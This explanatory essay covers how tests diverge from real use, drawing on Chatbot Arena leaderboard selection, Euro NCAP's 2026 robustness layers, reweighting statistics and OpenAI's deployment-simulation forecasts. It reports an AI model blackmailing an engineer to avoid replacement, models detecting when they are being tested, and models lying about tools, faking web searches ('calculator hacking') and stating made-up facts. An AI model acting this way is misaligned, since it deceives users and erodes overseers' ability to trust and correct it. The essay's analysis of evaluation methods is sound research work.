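Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the difference. If that margin is the usual 95% range, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

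They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. This case is less clearly unfair, because if one version really is better, choosing it is ordinary product development, and users benefit when the company releases it. However, the Arena did not guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

Private testing also gives a company more of the requests that Arena visitors type, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. It had adapted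 to the tastes of one group of users, which may differ from those of a company's customers.

The study has weaknesses. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, although they disclose this. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they estimated the advantage by simulation. Their paper gives conflicting figures for its size: a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Private testing is well documented, but there is little evidence of how far it moved any particular company up the rankings.

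### Cars tuned to the test

Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, has described something similar in car testing. His team tried small changes to its tests, such as moving the car slightly to one side or placing another car next to the target. He told Auto Express in 2025 that these changes had a "tremendous effect" on performance. He said Euro NCAP concluded that some manufacturers were tuning their systems "to perform well in our tests, and not in real-world situations", while others were thorough and designed for real roads.

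A car can perform better in a test than on the road even if its software doesn't recognise the test. An engineer who adjusts the braking until it passes a published scenario may stop there, because further work earns no more points. The system then works in the tested position but fails slightly to the left of it.

Palao's statement is worth taking seriously because he has seen results that the public has not, but he named no manufacturers and gave no figures. His team observed sensitivity to small changes. Tuning to the test could explain this, but a detector can also be fragile without such tuning. If Euro NCAP published how much each car's results changed, outsiders could at least check whether the cars did better in the official scenarios than in others of equal difficulty.

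### Companies that publish bad news

Developers publish results that make their products look dangerous, which they would not do if they cared only about good scores. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in an invented office scenario, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI disclosed the incidents that led it to pause internal use of one model.

These cases are a serious problem for a simple version of the incentive account, but a narrower version, in which the pressure falls mainly on results with direct financial or legal consequences, is still plausible. An extra gram of officially measured CO2 can cost a manufacturer millions of euros, and a reading above the limit could close a factory in Gujarat. An alarming result from a test set in a fictional office seldom decides whether a company may sell its model. Publishing it may even help the company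 by showing candour or attracting researchers who want to work on the problem, though this is speculative. Some staff probably publish such results because they think people should know. Outsiders can't tell how many alarming results a company has not published.

Ratings bodies have also made their tests harder. IIHS added darkness, Euro NCAP has begun to vary its scenarios, and the EU replaced a fuel test that had become too easy. IIHS made its test harder partly because the insurers that fund it pay for crashes, so they gain from a test that predicts them. A rating also stops being useful to buyers once nearly every car gets the top mark.

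In two of these cases, data from real use came before the harder test. IIHS published its study of pedestrian crashes several months before its first night ratings, and the Commission says the growing fuel gap motivated the new driving cycle. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a favourable test is easier to defend when nobody can see how the product performs in use.

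### How far the experiments reach

Only the Gujarat study changed incentives at random and measured what happened to the reports. It shows that false results can be caused by auditors depending on the companies they audit while nobody checks their work. The Arena experiment with identical copies shows how much a company can benefit from chance by selecting among results, but not why it would do so. Car manufacturers' motives are inferred from timing, the size of the fines and what people such as Reynaert and Palao say.

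Nobody has randomly assigned evaluators to AI developers and compared the results, so the claim that developers' control makes their safety tests easier rests on analogy. The Gujarat auditors mostly seem to have misreported pollution, whereas a developer can report every number truthfully and still choose conditions that suit its model. The Gujarat regulator could also punish factories on the basis of honest reports, and without that threat the factories might have had little reason to clean up. A direct test would be difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with 473 factories in the Gujarat study. Researchers would have to randomise within companies, for example by letting outsiders choose the conditions for half of a model's evaluations and the developer for the rest.

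## Detecting and correcting the gap by calculation

Outsiders rarely decide how a company tests its product, but they can sometimes work out afterwards whether the test conditions were easier than those in real use, and by how much. To do this, they need the test results broken down by condition and some record of the conditions in real use.

Suppose a second version of the invented braking test has 400 runs: 320 in daylight, 60 on lit roads at night and 20 on unlit roads at night. The car fails in 34 of them, or 8.5%. As before, 50% of the car's encounters with pedestrians in real use happen in daylight, 20% on lit roads at night and 30% on unlit roads at night.

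### Comparing the test with logs of use

The simplest check is to compare the mix of conditions in the test with the mix in real use. Daylight makes up 80% of this test but half of use, while unlit roads make up 5% of the test and 30% of use. This comparison requires data on when and where encounters happen in use, but not on how often the brakes fail. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, similarly compares each app's share of recent use with its share of the data used to set the agent's risk threshold. The records of recent use don't have to show which actions went wrong.

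The log and the test have to count the same thing, such as encounters with pedestrians. Lin and colleagues cite a checklist under which researchers studying automated driving should match crashes and miles by geography, road type and operating conditions. A fleet could drive millions of miles on sunny motorways and still have almost no data on unlit town roads.

Researchers without logs of real use have to use a substitute, such as data on occupations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with 1,016 occupations and finds far too little management and legal work in the benchmarks. People in different jobs may not use agents equally, so this comparison is more useful for finding neglected areas than for deciding what share of the tasks each should have.

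### Training a classifier to tell test cases from real ones

Comparing shares only works for conditions that somebody recorded, but a classifier can find other differences. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes one version of this method. The analyst pools equal numbers of test cases and real cases, labels each by origin, trains a classifier on part of the pool and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets match, accuracy stays near 50%.

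In the invented example, a classifier that knew only the light could do no better than to label every daylight case "test" and every night case "use". It would be right about 80% of the test cases and 50% of the real ones, or 65% overall. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give the formula that connects the best possible accuracy, a*, to the total variation distance (TV) between the two mixes:

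$$\text{TV} = 2\left(a^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of cases that would have to move to another condition for the mixes to match, here 30%. It also limits how much of the gap the mix can explain, because moving 30% of cases can't change the failure rate by more than 30 points, even if the system always fails in one condition and never in another. But a classifier that is worse than the best possible one underestimates TV, so an accuracy near 50% is only weak evidence that a test is representative.

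Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, tried the check on logs from self-driving cars that all ran the same software. Their classifier was 53.3% accurate at telling one week from another in the same region, and 66.5% accurate at telling one region from another. Among the differences they found between weeks were more U-turns after a change of route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the cars slow down. This list is more useful than the accuracy figure because an engineer can judge which differences are likely to cause failures.

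Tests of language models are much easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". High accuracy shows that a test differs from real use, but not that it is easier, since a file name probably doesn't make a programming task easier.

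*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes another comparison, in which a judge model reads one transcript from real use and one from a test, then picks the more realistic one. If the judge can't tell them apart, it picks the test transcript half the time. Trivial clues can spoil this measure, so the researchers balanced the order of the two transcripts and standardised the order of the data fields in some of the files.

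Evaluators can use a classifier's scores to make prompts look more natural. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), targeted rewriting raised the share of prompts that a probe classed as deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random rewriting raised it only to 15.1%. But natural wording doesn't fix the mix of conditions tested. Very realistic questions about headaches are still a poor test for a chatbot whose users mostly ask about medicines.

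### Publishing a forecast and checking it

A forecast can show whether a system fails more often in use than in testing under what look like the same conditions, which neither logs nor a classifier can show. The developer states the failure rate it expects and how it will count failures, then measures the rate the same way after release, as OpenAI has done for some ChatGPT models.

If the car's manufacturer forecast from the raw result that 8.5% of encounters would end in failure, and 22.5% did in use, the real rate would be 2.6 times the forecast. If it had adjusted for the mix of conditions and forecast 22.5%, but the real rate was 30%, the mix it assumed could not explain the remaining 7.5 points. The cause might be wet roads, or owners driving on unlit roads more than the manufacturer expected. The manufacturer can find out only after people have started using the car.

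### Reweighting step by step

An analyst who knows the shares of use can correct the 8.5% without any more runs. Each run gets a weight, which is its condition's share of use divided by its share of the test:

$$w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

| | Daylight | Lit night | Unlit night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 320 | 60 | 20 | 400 |
| Failures | 16 | 6 | 12 | 34 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 10% | 60% | 8.5% |
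| Share of test | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of use | 50% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 1.33 | 6 | |
| Runs × weight | 200 | 80 | 120 | 400 |
| Failures × weight | 10 | 8 | 72 | 90 |

The corrected failure rate is 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. Each daylight run counts as less than one because the test had too many of them, and each unlit run counts as six.

The classifier gives the same weights. In a pool with equal numbers of test cases and real cases, 50 of every 130 daylight cases come from real use, so a daylight case has a 38.5% probability of being real. Dividing that by the 61.5% probability that it is a test case gives a weight of 0.625. Analysts use this method to reweight when the conditions have no names, as with sound recordings or driving logs.

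The correction makes the estimate less precise. With n(c) runs under each condition, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_c p(c)^2\,\frac{r(c)\,\big(1-r(c)\big)}{n(c)}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

compared with 1.4 points for the raw 8.5%. The 20 unlit runs account for more than 90% of the uncertainty (measured as variance). If the testers had moved 100 of the daylight runs to unlit roads, the standard error would have been only 1.7 points.

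Survey statisticians often summarise the loss of precision as an effective sample size, using a formula named after Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{400^2}{952} \approx 168$$

By this measure, the 400 weighted runs are worth about 168 equally weighted ones. That figure is slightly too high. Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as the documentation of *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting surveys, explains, but in this test the runs with the largest weights also fail most often. A random sample of about 148 encounters from use would have the same standard error of 3.4 points. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that the formula's derivation involves so many approximations that it is hard to call the result a reasonable estimate.

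A large effective sample size doesn't make a test representative. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with real ones, cautions that the measure describes only how concentrated the weights are. A test of 400 runs, all in daylight, would have equal weights and an effective sample size of 400, even though it included no night runs.

### When the correction is worth making

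Reweighting removes a bias and adds random error, so it helps only if the bias is the larger problem. Lu and colleagues derive the rule for their own method, and the same reasoning applies here. Weighting gives the smaller expected squared error when

$$\text{bias}^2 > \text{SE}_{\text{weighted}}^2 - \text{SE}_{\text{raw}}^2$$

In the example, weighting improves the estimate if the bias is more than about 3.1 points, and the bias is 14 points. If the bias were two points, the raw result would usually be the better estimate. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar case, in which every weighted model predicted students' maths scores less accurately than the unweighted one. The weights were used to train a model rather than score a test, but they also reduced accuracy by adding variance.

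Analysts often cap large weights to limit this variance, as both *CORA* and Lu and colleagues do. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a softer alternative, raising the weights to a tunable power. But when a test is run mostly under easy conditions, the few runs under hard conditions have the largest weights, so shrinking those weights moves the estimated failure rate back towards the uncorrected one, which is too low. In the example, a cap of 3 raises the effective sample size from 168 to 281 but lowers the estimated failure rate from 22.5% to 15.9%.

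Lu and colleagues used one week of real driving logs to estimate how often passengers would have an uncomfortable ride in two other weeks. The weighted estimates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the true rates. This was a fairly easy case, since their classifier could barely distinguish the weeks. Their procedure stops without making a correction when the two sets of data differ too much.

*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results. The researchers took 1,620 recordings of places such as streets and vehicles and treated only some of them as labelled. They chose the labelled recordings in five ways, estimated the software's accuracy on the whole collection, and repeated this 500 times. Weights from a classifier worked well when the labelled recordings were chosen to be as different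 from one another as possible. The weights overshot when the recordings were chosen as typical of clusters, and made no difference when the recordings were those the software was least sure about. In the last case, the labelled set probably lacked recordings that the software found easy, and weighting can't make up for missing recordings.

An analyst also has to check which mix of prompts the weights reproduce. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark prompts in different people's styles. Some rewrites fail, so it reweights the scores to restore the original benchmark's mix of easy and hard prompts. This makes the comparison between styles fair, but if the original benchmark was easier than real use, the reweighted one will be too.

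Outsiders often can't do these calculations because developers don't publish the necessary counts. Kaur examined nine public safety disclosures and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### If nobody tested at night

Reweighting fails when a condition has no test runs, because its weight would be its share of use divided by zero. If the car was tested only in daylight and its brakes failed 5% of the time, but half of its use is at night, daylight use contributes 2.5 points to the overall failure rate. Night use could contribute anything from zero, if the brakes always work at night, to 50 points, if they never do. The failure rate in use is therefore between 2.5% and 52.5%, even if the 5% is exactly right.

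The range is as wide as the untested share of use. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the same logic early in the pandemic, when Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people. Without any assumption about the other 99.5%, the test results showed almost nothing about how many people had caught the virus.

Tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person, so untested people were presumably no more likely to be infected than tested people. Few would dispute this assumption. Combined with limits on how often the tests missed an infection, it narrowed the range for the Illinois infection rate to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

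For braking, the comparable assumption is that the car fails at least as often at night as by day. This raises the lowest possible overall failure rate from 2.5% to 5% but leaves the highest at 52.5%, so it gives a buyer no reassurance. Testing on lit roads at night would help more. If the car failed there 10% of the time, the range would shrink to 4.5–34.5%. It would still span 30 points because 30% of use would be on unlit roads at night, where the car hasn't been tested.

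### What a clean result can establish

A test with no failures at all calls for a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this calculation, the rule of three, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They meant it for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. After 300 clean runs in daylight, the car's daylight failure rate is probably below 1%. Those runs, like Kaur's 520 clean prompts, are no evidence about other conditions, such as darkness. If half the driving is at night, the overall failure rate could still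 be as high as 50.5%.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Kaur points out that benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, so the answers tend to succeed or fail together. With groups of m similar prompts and a correlation ρ within each group, the number of prompts is worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the 300 runs were 30 set-ups repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 158 independent runs, and the upper limit would be nearer 1.9% than 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, not an exact correction.

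Averaging the limits for separate conditions can make the overall limit too pessimistic. If a car has 100 clean runs in each of three equally common conditions, the limit for each is 3%, and so is their average, but the 300 runs together support an overall limit of about 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because this pessimism builds up. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for also using other knowledge, through a Bayesian estimate. For an untested night condition, that could include results from similar cars, though cars differed widely in the IIHS night tests, which suggests caution.

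*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a newer method, which sets an upper limit on the probability that the next case will show a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The researchers tried it on 4,961 real coding sessions by repeatedly drawing 3,000 at random and comparing each limit with the true probability. The draws came from the same sessions the limit was meant to describe, so the method, like the rule of three, applies only to the conditions sampled in the test. After a daylight-only test, for example, it would give an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure only in daylight.

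### Uncertain shares and conditions that are too broad

Analysts seldom know the exact shares of use, but they can try a range of plausible values. If unlit roads account for between 20% and 40% of encounters, with daylight making up the difference, the failure rate in the example is between 17% and 28%. Even the lowest rate is double the raw 8.5%, so a buyer can be confident that the test was too easy without knowing the exact mix. If analysts know nothing about the shares, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, the lowest and highest rates for a single condition.

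A condition can also be too broad. If all 20 unlit runs were on dry roads, but a third of unlit encounters in use were on wet roads, where the brakes failed 90% of the time, the true failure rate would be 70% on unlit roads and 25.5% overall. Reweighting by light alone would still give 22.5%. Lu and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

Splitting conditions more finely reduces this error but leaves fewer runs in each condition. Evaluators can instead assume a limit on how strongly the unrecorded factor could affect the result and report the resulting range. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) develops such bounds for language models.

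### Average or worst condition

Even a perfectly reweighted average can hide the failures that matter most to some people. The car in the example fails in 22.5% of encounters overall, and in 60% of those on unlit roads. An insurer that covers thousands of typical drivers needs the average, but someone who drives home on unlit roads every night needs the 60% figure, which also doesn't depend on an estimate of how often each condition occurs.

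The worst-condition figure is less precise because it comes from fewer runs. Twelve failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. Picking the worst of many conditions also exaggerates the problem, just as picking the best of 27 model versions inflates a leaderboard score. If a car failed 10% of the time in each of ten conditions and had 20 runs in each, the worst observed failure rate would average about 21%. A second set of runs in the worst condition would show how much of the excess was due to chance.

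An average is almost useless for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. They suggest deliberately sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias by giving those conversations weights below one. This produces a usable average and enough hard cases to study, but only if the sample includes the conditions that cause the disaster.

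Publishing the number of runs and failures for every condition makes the choice between the two figures less important. The insurer can then weight the results by how much its customers drive in each condition, the delivery firm with daytime vans can use the 5%, and the driver on unlit roads can see both the 60% and the 20 runs it is based on.

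## Redesigning tests around variation and real use

No calculation can supply results for conditions that nobody tested, so some testers have changed their tests. In 2026, Euro NCAP began to vary the conditions on its test tracks, and OpenAI published a method for testing an unreleased model on past requests from OpenAI's users. Euro NCAP's change mainly widens the range of conditions tested, while OpenAI's method is meant to match the mix of conditions in real use.

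### Small changes to a standard crash test

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has split the points for frontal and lane-departure collisions into three parts, as Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. About 80% go to the "standard range" of basic combinations of speed and point of impact. Another 10% or so go to the "extended range" of harder combinations, such as higher speeds or a target that only slightly overlaps the front of the car. The last 10% go to "robustness layers", which are changes to a standard test, such as a slightly faster pedestrian or a parked car near the crossing.

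The ranges alone make the tests much broader. The scenario in which the car follows another vehicle that suddenly brakes used to have four versions, all with the same pair of speeds and the same point of impact. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact, so there could be up to 77 versions before Euro NCAP adds a layer.

No laboratory can run them all for every car, so Euro NCAP asks the manufacturer for predictions and checks a random sample. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) sets out the procedure:

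1. The manufacturer predicts a result for every combination of speed and impact point, on a colour scale from green (best) to red (worst). It also states which layers the car can handle.
2. For each scenario, Euro NCAP picks three to five standard combinations at random, and two extended ones.
3. It draws one layer at random from those that the manufacturer has claimed and that a test track can reproduce.
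4. The laboratory runs the standard checks with that layer added.
5. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer in that scenario. The laboratory repeats the check without the layer and leaves it out of the remaining ones.

A car that fails the same layer in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, loses the points for that layer in all scenarios with that kind of road user. A car must also earn at least half the standard-range points in a scenario to get any layer points there, so layer points can't make up for poor basic performance.

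The layers in the draw change the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or direction, or put a human driver in control. In the driver layer, a person takes over the steering from the robot four seconds before the expected collision, and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the target. This covers some of the inattentive drivers the older tests left out.

A car can pass a layer and still hit the target. When the pedestrian walks 3 km/h faster than normal, for example, the car only has to stay out of the red band. At a test speed of 60 km/h, the red band covers impact speeds above 30 km/h, so a car could hit the dummy at nearly 30 km/h and pass.

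The random draw gives manufacturers a reason to make honest claims. Suppose a manufacturer claims all four layers available for the draw in a pedestrian-crossing scenario, but the car can't cope with one of them. The draw has a one-in-four chance of picking that layer. Over three such scenarios, the chance of picking it at least once is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%$$

The random re-checks of auditors in Gujarat worked on the same principle, but the penalty here is milder because the manufacturer mostly loses points that the car had not earned. False predictions in the standard range carry a larger penalty. If a manufacturer simply declares its predictions and two out of three checks fail, it gets no standard-range points for that scenario.

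### Trials with cones, parked cars and different clothes

Before choosing the layers, Euro NCAP's laboratories tried many small changes to ordinary tests on four cars. In tests such as an adult crossing from the far side of the road, they added speed bumps, traffic cones, parked cars or a second pedestrian, dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, and made the car weave by about 20 or 40 cm.

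Palao and colleagues report that some cars that scored well in the ordinary test reacted much less effectively after a minor change, such as a parked vehicle on the near side of the road, a few cones along the car's path, or an object that partly hid the pedestrian. Their examples of large effects don't include clothing, although it made a dramatic difference to two of the three cars in the IIHS night experiment. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position caused large drops more often than changes to its surroundings.

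These trials support the claim that a good score at one test point can hide fragile performance, but they don't show how common that is. They covered four cars, which can't represent the whole market, and the laboratories graded each change by whether it affected none, fewer than half, more than half or all of a car's runs. For low-speed collisions, Euro NCAP had limited results from a single car, which did well.

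*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, describes a separate experiment on why performance might drop. It compared readings from one production-grade camera and one radar on a test car, with and without the layers. Darkness greatly reduced how often the camera detected the target, and an unusual target angle also caused it some trouble. The layers barely affected the radar. The experiment tested only the sensors, so it can't show whether a complete car would have braked.

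### Rain, fog and glare still depend on the manufacturer

The reform is weakest on weather. Euro NCAP's scenario for a pedestrian crossing from the near side has ten layers, but only four can come up in the random draw. For the other six, which include rain, sun glare and unusual clothing, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own data from real roads. It may ask for a track check of two of these six, headlamp glare and roadside clutter.

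Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), manufacturers should support each claim with at least three video clips, of three to five seconds each, in which the system recognises the road user under the condition in question. They should also report detection rates and the share of driving on wet roads, but may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP says it uses the figures only to judge whether each manufacturer has made a reasonable effort, not to compare manufacturers.

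Three short clips can show that a system sometimes recognises a pedestrian in rain, but not how often it fails to or whether the car stops in time on a wet road. Manufacturers must declare that the system's strategy for avoiding a collision stays the same in these conditions, but the same strategy can still produce a longer stopping distance.

Rain and fog also count for little. They share one of the ten layers with dirt and ice, and that layer is worth about 1% of the scenario's points, since all ten together are worth about 10%. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still earn a moderate to good rating, and that this part of the assessment is not fully independent. They call the reliance on manufacturers' data a transitional measure.

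Euro NCAP has postponed all layers for low-speed collisions until its next update in 2029, when it also expects to give robustness more weight. It already checks on real roads, rather than a test track, whether cars display the correct speed limit, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026) from ETSC, a European road-safety organisation.

The choice of layers rests partly on crash records. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues found that the car and pedestrian were crossing paths in straight lines in 52–69% of pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data. In the German records, something may have blocked the view in about 41% of these crashes. That is a good reason to test with parked vans and bins in the way, although these are again shares of crashes, not of encounters.

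The same researchers chose only variations that a test track could reproduce reliably, so repeatability still limits what Euro NCAP tests. They also note that the 2026 tests add only one variation at a time. A car that copes with each variation separately could still fail when a fast-walking pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from behind a bin. Clothing and street lighting interacted in a similar way in the IIHS experiment. Vinnova's *Verification methods for robust driver assist system performance 3*, a project summary from Sweden's innovation agency, expects relevant crash scenarios to be missing even after the update.

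Staff at Volvo and Toyota helped write the crash analysis, and manufacturers were part of the working group that designed the layers. Their engineers are useful because they know what current systems can do, but the companies benefit if the group decides that a difficult condition is impractical to test.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, takes its test conditions directly from use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

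1. Take a random sample of messages that people recently sent to an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the model that judges the replies, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
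5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

If h₁ to hₙ are the sampled conversation openings, and f equals 1 when the judge finds misbehaviour in a reply and 0 when it doesn't, the forecast for new model X is

$$\hat{r}(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(X(h_i)\big)$$

This is an unweighted average, because a random sample of real openings already contains typing errors, half-finished questions and rare dialects in roughly the right proportions. Using real openings also removes most of the clues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

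### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tried the method on releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. They first checked whether it predicted the direction of change for types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. In 13 cases, the rate of such content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts.

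Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts and they therefore gave no prediction in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a much smaller lead. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate changed little, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

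Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical (median) forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
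| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Someone who relied on the forecast would have stopped worrying about the behaviour while it was becoming more common.

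Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score on the measure chosen in advance was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecasts were closer for eight. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will change. But a forecast of no change can never alert a developer to a new problem, which is the main reason to make a forecast.

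The researchers registered a first version of their forecasts on March 6, 2026, improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their method. The results for earlier models are retrospective, including the finding that the method would have uncovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

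### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own period of use:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{rate in use}} = \frac{r(\text{old openings})}{r(\text{new openings})} \times \frac{r(\text{new openings})}{\text{rate in use}}$$

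Here r is GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour in the replay. The first fraction measures the effect of a change in what people ask, and the second measures how faithfully the replay reproduces the product. They correspond to the two sums in the longer formula for the test-use gap, but as ratios instead of differences. The two errors can partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were small.

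Most of the largest errors came from the replay. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this problem.

Tool use is harder to reproduce in a test. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact websites hundreds of times in one task, and an unreleased model could do real damage if a test let it act on live systems. OpenAI therefore replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses. A judge model was then given pairs of real and imitated sessions and had to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when GPT-5.4 had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when GPT-5.4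 could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. This is encouraging, but the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a different model or an experienced programmer might notice things it missed.

The replay also stops after one reply. The earlier turns come from an older model and a person responding to it, so the simulation can't show how a user would react to the new model, or how an early mistake might affect the rest of the conversation. Preliminary experiments with more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misconduct and disallowed content, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes that build up over a long conversation.

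### People and events missing from the replay

A forecast describes only the kinds of use in the sample, so it is an extrapolation for temporary chats, business accounts and the other uses that OpenAI excluded. Forecasts are also less reliable when a new model gains abilities that older ones lacked, because the sampled conversations took place before people could use those abilities.

Tests also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A hypothetical service handling a billion messages a day could produce almost 5,000 cases a day of a behaviour just below that limit.

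### A weaker version for outsiders

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The people in these conversations agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for behaviours such as deception grew from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

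An outside auditor could therefore use public chats to find a large problem, but not to check a developer's claim that a rate had fallen by a third. So far, the method has worked only for OpenAI's chat models. WildChat comes from users of earlier OpenAI models, so it may be a worse guide to how people use another company's product.

### The two reforms compared

| | Euro NCAP's robustness framework | OpenAI's deployment simulation |
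|---|---|---|
| Source of conditions | Crash records, limited by what a track can repeat | Recent conversations with an older model |
| Mix of conditions | Depends on the scoring rules | Close to that of the sampled users |
| Result | A score | A failure rate for each behaviour |
| Who carries out the test | Independent laboratories, plus manufacturers' data for weather and glare | The developer |
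| Comparison with use afterwards | Not part of the rating | Part of the method |

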